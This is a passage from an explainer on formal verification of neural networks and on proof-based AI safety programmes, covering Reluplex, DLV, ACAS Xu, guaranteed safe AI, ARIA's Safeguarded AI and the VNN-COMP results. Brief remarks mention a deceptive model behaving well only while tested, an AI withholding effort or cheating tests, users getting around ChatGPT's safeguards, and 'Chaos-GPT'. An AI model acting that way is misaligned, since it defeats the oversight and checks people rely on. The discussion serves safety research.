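# Formal verification of neural networks as a route to AI safety guarantees

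## What it means to prove a property of a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. Testing means running the network on some of those inputs and checking the answers. Engineers have long used both methods on hardware and ordinary software. The field of neural network verification in its present form dates from about 2017, when the first tools that could handle hundreds of nodes appeared.

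Two research programmes aim to make AI safe by proof. Researchers in the older one write software that proves facts about a trained network itself. Those in the other, which took shape from 2023, hold that only proofs can make powerful AI safe, and most of the proofs they call for concern the software and hardware around the AI. The basic vocabulary comes from the older programme and is easiest to learn on a network small enough to work through by hand.

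### Networks, specifications and verifiers

A trained network is a fixed function that turns one list of numbers into another. The inputs might be pixel values or sensor readings. The outputs are often scores, one for each possible decision, and the best score determines the decision. Layers of nodes compute the outputs from the inputs. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed numbers (weights), adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. Many networks use ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A ReLU node is active when its sum is positive and inactive when it is negative.

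The ReLUs divide the network's function into many linear pieces joined at creases, and nearly all the difficulty of verification comes from the number of pieces. Without the ReLUs, the network would be a single linear function, and linear programming, the standard method for optimising under linear constraints, could easily find its largest value over a region.

A *specification* is a precise requirement that, for every input in a given set, the network's output lies in a given set. Testing can refute a specification by finding an input on which it fails, called a *counterexample*, but cannot prove one, because even a small region contains far more inputs than anyone can try. A *verifier* is a program that proves a specification, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. It is *sound* if it never reports a false specification as proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always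 finds a proof or a counterexample.

Soundness is essential, since an unsound "proof" is worth little more than a passed test. Completeness is less so. A program that quickly proves most true specifications and gives up on the rest may be more useful than one that would take a thousand years to settle every question. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines verification more broadly, including statistical guarantees with a stated error tolerance for cases where a mathematical proof is hard to get.

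### A network with two ReLUs

One claim we could try to prove about the network z = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is that z never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Testing x = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 gives outputs of 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. All five outputs satisfy this claim, but infinitely many values of x remain untested.

The method that covers them all with the least computation is *bound propagation*, which computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on each node's value, layer by layer, from the limits on the input. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x. Each ReLU therefore outputs something between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. The output could reach 2 only if x and −x were both 1, and simple interval bounds don't account for the two nodes sharing an input. A verifier that used only these bounds would be sound but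 incomplete, and it could not determine whether the claim holds.

Splitting on the sign of x makes the proof work. If x is zero or more, the second ReLU outputs 0 and z = x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, the first ReLU outputs 0 and z = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every allowed input, so z ≤ 1 and the claim holds.

Each ReLU has two states, so n ReLUs have 2^n combinations of states, and each extra ReLU doubles the work for a verifier that checks them one by one. For 300 ReLUs, there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Many are empty or trivial (in the example, both nodes can be active only at x = 0), but a verifier has to identify these without checking every combination.

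### How Reluplex avoids most of the splitting

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) described a solver that delays splitting as long as possible. The name combines ReLU with simplex, a classic algorithm for systems of linear constraints. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

To prove z ≤ 1.5, the solver looks for an allowed x that gives a larger z. Such an x is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the claim. To set up this search, the solver replaces each ReLU node with a pair of variables, one for its input and one for its output. The rest of the network is then a set of linear equations, which simplex can handle.

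Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs, one at a time, those that fall outside their limits. Reluplex extends this method by temporarily allowing the trial values for a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent with the ReLU function, then repairing those inconsistencies too.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this on the same two-node network, with x between 0 and 1, by asking whether z can lie between 0.5 and 1. Every variable starts at 0. The output z is too small, so the solver raises it to 0.5. This means z no longer equals the sum of the two node outputs, so the solver raises the first node's output to 0.5. That node's input is still 0, which doesn't match its new output, so the solver raises the input to 0.5 as well. This input must equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The second node's input must equal −x, so it becomes −0.5, and its output of 0 is already correct. All the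 constraints now hold, so the solver has found a solution, x = 0.5, without splitting on either node.

Once the solver has repaired the same pair five times, a threshold the team found by experiment, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the node active and one with it inactive. It also tightens bounds as it runs. Suppose z had to be at least 1.5 in the earlier example. The second node contributes at most 1, so the first must contribute at least 0.5. The first node is therefore active, and x is at least 0.5. Then −x is negative, so the second node outputs 0 and z equals x, which cannot exceed 1. This contradicts the requirement that z be at least 1.5, so the claim is proved without a split. On real networks, the team often found that after splits on about 10 percent of the ReLUs, bound tightening settled the rest.

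The method is sound and complete in theory because, in the worst case, it splits every ReLU into its two linear cases and is left with ordinary linear problems. The 2017 program, however, used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots (the basic simplex step) and rebuilt its equations when the error passed one millionth, but Katz and colleagues said that this did not guarantee soundness. Wrong answers are still a problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools in that year's round of the field's annual contest.

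### How hard the problem is in general

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly (here, by running the network on the proposed counterexample), and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. Katz and colleagues argued this by encoding 3-SAT as a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has the form "this or that or the other". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of a, b and c is 1, and equals 0 when all three are 0, so one ReLU can represent one clause. A list of n clauses can then be satisfied exactly when their n expressions can add up to n.

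That proof had two gaps. Network inputs are real numbers, and the extra nodes meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 also let ½ through. The proof also assumed without justification that, whenever counterexamples exist, at least one has a reasonably short description. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) fixes both gaps and shows that the problem is still hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the problem becomes a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). So if the number of ReLUs stays below some constant, the original problem can also be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

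NP-completeness implies that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can settle every question of this kind in polynomial time. It does not show that 2^n steps are necessary or that any particular trained network is hard to verify, and it does not rule out a fast verifier that sometimes returns no answer. But good performance has to come from structure in the networks and specifications people actually use, so claims about speed need experimental evidence.

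### The collision-avoidance experiment

Reluplex became known for an experiment on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. The design relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and that size was a concern for certified avionics hardware. Engineers had trained 45 networks to replace the table, which together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It scores five possible advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

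Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that these simulations could not show the absence of faults, because a continuous function can go wrong between any two simulated points. Researchers already knew that slight changes to an input could make trained networks fail, and nobody can check a large network by reading it.

Later work on the same prototype supports them. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from every possible near-collision, rounding the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid, and usually found a real failure within a minute. They also ran 150 million random simulations for the case where the aircraft are closing vertically, which produced about seven failures.

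Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on just one. The times below are totals for the networks on which the solver reached an answer.

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
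| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
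| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

In total, about ten days of running time produced 130 proofs, 36 refutations and 5 timeouts. The solver's nested splits stayed far below 300 deep, and the greatest average depth for any property was 69. On eight easier questions with a four-hour limit, the best general-purpose solver answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

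Refutations are also instructive, because they can reveal a fault in either the network or the specification. Checking Property 8 exposed a real disagreement between a network and the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had also found this disagreement, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the team attributed this to a fault in the specification and judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

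Each of these properties also concerns a single run of a network, but avoiding a collision depends on a long sequence of runs, with an aircraft turning between them. Bak and Tran could therefore find near-collisions in a system with many proved properties. The 2017 result no longer stands out as a computing feat. Ladner and colleagues list the ten properties as one benchmark among many, with 186 instances and a limit of 116 seconds for each.

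Katz and colleagues also tested *local robustness*, a specification that needs no knowledge of aviation. It requires a network's decision to stay the same under all small changes to a given input, which in their version meant changing each coordinate by at most δ. They tested one network at five inputs, with five values of δ. At one input, the solver found a counterexample for δ = 0.05 in 24 seconds and proved robustness for δ = 0.025 in about ten minutes, so the true limit lies between the two. Proofs for larger values of δ took far longer. At another input, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1. Checking a global version, which covers all inputs at once, requires two copies of the network side by side, and the team managed it only on small networks.

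### Searching the neighbourhood of an image

A second early line of work started from image recognition. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (preprint 2016, published 2017), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues were thinking of the cameras in self-driving cars. Changes too small for a person to notice could make a good classifier mistake a car for a bird or a frog. Classifiers are usually judged by their average error, which can be very low even when a critical stop sign is misread, so the researchers wanted assurance about individual decisions.

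Nobody can write down what makes a picture a picture of a car, so Huang and colleagues defined safety for a network's decision on a single image. Their definition uses a region around the image in which a person would give every image the same label, and a set of manipulations such as scratches or changes of lighting. The decision is safe if no manipulation within the region changes the network's label. This is local robustness again, with the user choosing which changes count.

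Their tool, DLV, searches exhaustively for a label change. To make the search finite, it moves through the region in fixed steps, which is reasonable for digital images because pixel values are whole numbers. The search is conclusive only if the steps are small enough that no label change between neighbouring points can go undetected, and they concede that computing such steps is impractical. DLV therefore maps the region into the first hidden layer, picks finer steps there, and repeats the process in deeper layers. It uses Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, to do the checking.

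A toy network with two inputs shows why the refinement is needed. The network classified points as above or below a curve, and DLV checked a square around one point. DLV tried nine grid points in the input layer, and all had the same label, so it counted the decision as safe at that level. But the square also contained points with the other label, and DLV found one when it searched the finer grid in the first hidden layer.

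On full-sized networks, DLV has to search selectively. In one test on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, changing 6,346 of the 3.2 million values in the second layer was enough to change one street sign's label to "bird house". For another sign, DLV found no label change while working with 20,000 of those values and reported the image safe. That verdict covers less than one percent of the layer, at a particular step size, and assumes that different features of an image can vary independently. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "safe" verdict on a large network is closer to very systematic testing than to a theorem about all nearby images.

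Katz and colleagues objected that Huang and colleagues' proof by discretisation holds only if the finite set of points correctly represents the infinite region, whereas their own method, Reluplex, covers the whole region. Huang and colleagues replied that the benefit of handling continuous regions was not yet clear, and that a method which encodes the whole network at once might never scale to networks of practical size. Reluplex had handled 300 ReLUs, while a network for reading handwritten digits had 630,016 by their count.

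## The case for requiring proofs of safety from powerful AI

Reluplex and DLV try to prove properties of a finished network. *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, starts instead with the machines that a dangerous AI would need. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to surpass the best humans at skills such as hacking and persuasion, and they assume that some AGIs will be hostile or controlled by hostile people. They propose that powerful hardware should run a program or carry out an action only after checking a mathematical proof that doing so meets a specification people have set.

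The argument starts from the fact that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker only has to confirm that each step follows from the rules. The checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

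If a checker verifies a proof, it doesn't matter who wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, made the same point about current language models: if one hallucinates nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. People still have to trust the checker and the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof, but never the checker.

### A chip that runs only certified programs

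Suppose programs on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs large AI models, may not send data to an address outside an approved list. A developer or an AI delivers a program with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys this rule on every input. The chip checks the proof before the program starts and does not run the program if any step is invalid. A program delivered with such a proof is called *proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis for simpler properties, such as never confusing one type of data with another.

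The check is worthless if an attacker can bypass it, so the chip has to be *provably compliant hardware*, meaning physical hardware that provably meets a specification. Here, the specification is that the chip can run only programs with valid proofs. A *provable contract* is a rule that secure hardware enforces before it allows an action. The chip's contract might require signatures from its owner and a regulator as well as the proof, and similar contracts could control drones or DNA synthesisers. A *provable meta-contract* governs changes to the rules, for example by setting the vote needed to add an address to the list. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose that the hardware erase its cryptographic keys when sensors detect tampering, so that an attacker could destroy a chip but not take it over. They concede that this gives vandals an easy way to disable hardware.

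Tegmark and Omohundro apply the scheme to a hypothetical terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA, and spreads the virus by drone. The design software would release only designs with a proof that they are safe for humans, and the GPUs, the synthesiser and the drones would each require their own proofs. The group would have to defeat all of these checks. It is much harder to say what a proof that a virus is harmless would look like.

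Safety training does not constrain someone who can alter the model, but that person still needs chips, which is the reason to put the checks in hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that one of Meta's language models leaked within a week of the company sharing it with researchers, and that an anonymous hacker turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT", with the goal of destroying humanity. They would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the check, and they compare this to the approval of new drugs, with automatic enforcement.

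### Programs in place of neural networks

Tegmark and Omohundro write that the certified programs, unlike those Reluplex checks, "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look far too messy for formal verification. They call this view controversial. In their proposal, neural networks would discover the algorithms and the knowledge, and AI would then rewrite these as ordinary code with a proof attached.

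They argue that rewriting a trained network as a program need not reduce performance, because the strength of networks lies in learning. Small changes to a network's weights change its output smoothly, so training can follow the slope towards better weights, while a search through all possible Python programs has no slope to follow. Once trained, they argue, a network is only one way of organising parallel arithmetic, and other software could be just as efficient. They offer little evidence for this beyond the fact that older methods beat networks at simple tasks, such as interpolating between points in a few dimensions. They also say that learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code. Some of what those systems have learned may have no compact form, in which case the rewritten program could be as unwieldy as the network.

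An AI could do the rewriting by describing what it knows, much as physicists turned an intuition for falling objects into equations. Humans are the only species that does this well, so Tegmark and Omohundro worry that the task may require an AGI, and that by then it might be too late. Or a second AI could extract the algorithm from the first one's weights. This is the most ambitious aim of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally.

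The proposal depends on one of these routes working, so the limits of network verifiers, including the NP-completeness result, don't directly count against it. But if neither route works, there will be no powerful AI for the certified chips to run.

### From the strongest assurance to the only path

*Provably Safe Systems*, by Tegmark and Omohundro, calls the approach "the only path to controllable AGI" in its subtitle. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way, and will use it if it is malicious.

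If a fully described finite computer is safe, a proof of its safety exists even without relying on Gödel, since a list of every state it can reach, each one checked, would be a proof. But a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it or write it down. Even a memory of 300 bits has far too many states to list. A system may therefore be safe without anyone being able to prove it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could be safe without explicit proofs, but reply that people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate.

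That is a good reply, and it supports the claim that proof gives the strongest assurance. The claim that proof is "the only path" also requires that an adversary would find the fatal flaw before defenders do, and that no combination of imperfect barriers could reduce the risk to a level society would accept. Tegmark and Omohundro give reasons to expect determined attackers to succeed, such as a theoretical result that training which only makes bad behaviour rarer leaves a model open to adversarial prompts. They mostly leave the case for layered defences to others, writing that supporters of other approaches owe an explanation of "how they guarantee success".

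Their wording also varies. In the abstract, they call proof the only path that *guarantees* control, which is close to true by definition. Later they call it likely the only way to avoid existential risk, which is a forecast that also covers whether their own plan would work. A single factory making powerful chips without the check would undo much of the protection, and no theorem prevents someone from building such a factory.

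### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents a broader and more cautious version of the idea. Tegmark and Omohundro are among its 17 authors. Clark Barrett, another author, also co-authored Reluplex, so the two programmes share people as well as vocabulary.

*Guaranteed safe AI* combines three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The chip in the earlier example needed only a very simple world model because its rule concerned only the data a program sends. A rule that no action may injure anyone requires a model that also covers what happens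 after the data leaves the machine.

The definition allows guarantees of very different strength. The strongest is a proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs. A weaker one is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where nobody can find a proof or define harm exactly, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of that bound, provided the estimate converges with more computation. The world model and the specification can each be a single description, a set of them, or a probability distribution over them.

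Suppose society accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of some accident, and an AI system takes 1,000 actions a year that could cause it. The chance that at least one action causes the accident is no greater than the sum of the individual actions' risks. The verifier therefore only needs to show that each action carries a risk of at most 1 in 10 million.

Suppose the risk of an action is 1 in 100 million under one world model and 1 in 100,000 under another. If the modellers can justify giving the first model a weight of 99.9 percent, the average risk is about 1 in 50 million and the action can go ahead. If they cannot justify any weights, a situation known as Knightian uncertainty, a cautious verifier has to use the higher risk and block the action.

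Dalrymple and colleagues take civil engineering as their precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade, without engineers having to prove that a bridge could never fall.

Testing gives only a limited estimate of risk. Dalrymple and colleagues allow that if a driverless car covers a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is generous, since a car that fails on average once every million miles would have a 37 percent chance of covering that distance without a failure. The estimate also assumes that conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars. With AI models, attackers look for inputs that testers missed. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within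 a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

For these reasons, Dalrymple and colleagues expect model-based guarantees to become necessary for AI that substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows even low-level autonomy. This claim of necessity is easier to defend than "the only path" because it allows for a stated level of risk. However, the guarantees depend heavily on the world model, which has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, so a probability of 1 in 10 million means little if the model leaves out the way the accident happens.

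### Whether AI has made proofs cheap

In 2023, the whole plan depended on AI taking over the work of verifying software. People had already written verified software, including an entire operating-system kernel called seL4, but Tegmark and Omohundro said it had taken "gargantuan effort". They expected AI to take over partly because it could break proofs into pieces. If every step of a 40-step proof offers two choices, there are about a trillion candidates. Splitting it into two separate 20-step proofs reduces the total to about two million.

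The best test of the forecast so far came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the verification company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Formal verification had until then been too expensive for almost everyone, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

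The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which means running software on many generated inputs to try to make it crash. Each fuzz test has an entry point that passes arbitrary data to a library. The team converted these tests into specifications that cover all inputs up to a size limit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). The number of possible inputs under that limit has more than 150 million digits.

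The proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq, a proof-checking language. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a figure of around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. No person could review that much, so the result relies on the division of labour that Tegmark and Omohundro described, in which a mechanical checker verifies the work of an untrusted author. During the work, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the library libexpat.

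The guarantee covers only 239 entry points, not everything the libraries can do, and a library that returns wrong answers without crashing still satisfies it. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard, which is a stronger guarantee. The 123-library proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design much less common than x86. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof that covers a Linux process running a compiled x86 program from start to finish. Both projects worked on compiled code, which removes the need to trust the compiler, as Leip notes.

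Another experiment, from kirancodes.me, shows what can go wrong outside such limits. Claude spent a night attacking a compression program verified in the proof language Lean, using 16 fuzzers. The theorems had been removed so that Claude would not know the program was verified. According to the results quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program's own code. Claude found two bugs, both in parts that the proofs did not cover. One was in the Lean runtime, the support code that Lean programs need to run. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

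Recent work in mathematics also suggests that AI can reduce the work of writing formal proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof took 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion tokens (the word fragments a model writes). A separate program confirmed that the statement Claude had proved matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library. Most software has no such reference statement, so somebody has to decide what to prove.

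Most of that difficulty did not arise for the 123 libraries, because programmers had already written the fuzz tests and "does not crash" makes sense for any program. But Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to specifying and modelling. AI can help with this too. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found that Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 percent of the problems in a program-verification benchmark. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted humans to keep control of specification, with AI assisting.

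Their forecast about the effort proofs would require has largely come true for ordinary software, but the work on the libraries does not test whether anyone can prove claims about how a powerful AI will behave.

### ARIA's change of plan

The ease of producing proofs has already changed Safeguarded AI, the largest programme built on these ideas. It belongs to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verifiable "gatekeepers". One track would develop the verification tools, and another would fund machine-learning research to produce specialised AI that could use them.

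ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track in November 2025, shortly before applications for its main phase closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that general-purpose models would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team.

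ARIA put the effort into a broader toolkit instead. The tools had been meant for controlling physical systems such as power grids, and ARIA widened their scope to include software, hardware and systems of many AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of critical infrastructure. One reason he gave for the change was urgency, since AI might transform society sooner than he had assumed and results come faster in information technology. He also hoped AI companies would train their models on the tools. A model can sometimes cheat a set of tests, but it is much harder to cheat a checker that demands correctness in every case.

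Nora Ammann, the programme's new director and a co-author of the 2024 framework, wrote its second thesis, dated May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to the toolkit, and also gives a political reason for the change of direction. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The thesis cites an American military research programme in which verified components, such as seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

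Neural networks still have a place in the new thesis. One design pairs a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller, and the proof covers how all three behave together. Ammann also wants AI to search for certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Showing that it falls at every step until the system comes to rest proves that the system is stable, without tracing every path the system might take.

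Ammann lists as an open question how far the programme can rely on AI agents, since their usefulness still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. Although a checker can reject a bad proof, it cannot make an AI produce a good one if the AI is withholding effort.

The label "guaranteed safe AI" (GSAI) has also lost support. The newsletter "Progress in GSAI" became *Can we secure AI with formal methods* in late 2025. Its author still liked the 2024 paper but found the framework "very scifi", and saw more value in easier, less controversial work on AI security. The word "guarantee" also didn't convey the "swiss cheese" approach to safety, which combines several layers of defence, each with holes in different places.

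## How large a network can be verified

In 2017, Reluplex needed days to check networks with 300 ReLUs. Three tools in the 2026 competition completed each of the same checks within two minutes, and the best verifiers can now prove some properties of networks with millions of parameters. Both hardware and the methods verifiers use to compute bounds have improved since 2017.

### Linear bounds and branch and bound

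Simple bound propagation failed on the example network z = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) because it ignores the fact that both nodes depend on the same input. Linear bound propagation accounts for this by bounding each node with a linear function of x. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels out, which gives z ≤ 1 without any splitting.

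The same construction works for any ReLU whose input t lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output is at most u(t − l)/(u − l) and at least αt for any α from 0 to 1. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign needs no approximation, because it is already linear over the region. The verifier works back from the output, replacing each layer with its linear bounds, until it has a single linear function of the network's inputs. The extreme values of that function over a box are easy to compute.

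The lines are loose in places. At x = 0 the example network outputs 0, but the upper lines allow anything up to 1. In a deep network this looseness builds up from layer to layer, and the final bound may be too weak to prove a true claim. The verifier then uses *branch and bound*. Like Reluplex, it splits the problem on a ReLU whose sign is undecided, and computes new linear bounds for each case. It drops any case in which the bounds now prove the claim and splits the others again, though the running time is still exponential in the worst case.

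The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The α is the slope in the lower bound above, which the tool adjusts to make the final bound as tight as possible. The β refers to a method for including the splits in the bound calculation. Graphics processors can do this calculation quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a later addition that discards parts of the region already proved safe. It can more than halve the running time when verifying a Lyapunov function computed by a neural network.

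### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN won that 2025 competition and the next one. In 2026 the organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each instance consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer cost 150, and no answer scored nothing.

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the regular track's 3,373 instances, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck combines mostly known techniques, and it had trouble with many of the same benchmarks as α,β-CROWN. AI has evidently made it much easier to build a good verifier, but this one did not go far beyond the existing limits.

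The 94 percent is not an estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on a network someone wants to use. Participants vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and nearly a third of the instances come from a single benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only 128 ReLUs. A deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without any splitting, solved 46 percent. Some proposers, on the other hand, removed the easy instances from their benchmarks. Results for individual benchmarks are therefore more informative than the total:

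| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
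| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

VGG16, the largest network, has a perfect score of 18 proofs out of 18, and one of the smaller networks has the worst score. DLV could search VGG16 only selectively. The 18 proofs are a smaller advance on that than they may seem, because each covers changes to one image, and in some of them only a single pixel may change. Ladner and colleagues do not say how much the pixel values may change.

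The size of the input region matters because a ReLU makes verification harder only if its input is positive for some points in the region and negative for others. When the region is tiny, nearly every ReLU stays either on or off throughout it, so the network is almost linear there, however many parameters it has. If the region contains only one input, the verifier just has to run the network once.

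The vision transformers are a better guide to future verification problems, since large language models are transformers too. These two are very small by any standard outside verification, with only two or three layers, and they classify about 60 percent of images correctly. Each of an image's 3,072 colour values may change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The proposers had removed images that a basic method could settle, so the 123 proofs out of 200 understate the share of all images that a verifier could handle.

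A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of these instances, and no other tool produced a counterexample. I would not count this as a record or use it to choose a verifier, because the proposers had also removed the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools.

### What it costs to make a network verifiable

In certified training, developers train a network so that its bounds stay tight. The usual measure of success is *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier also proves locally robust. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks trained this way, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image for the verifier α,β-CROWN. Every colour value in an image may change at once, each by up to the allowed amount.

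| Images and allowed change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
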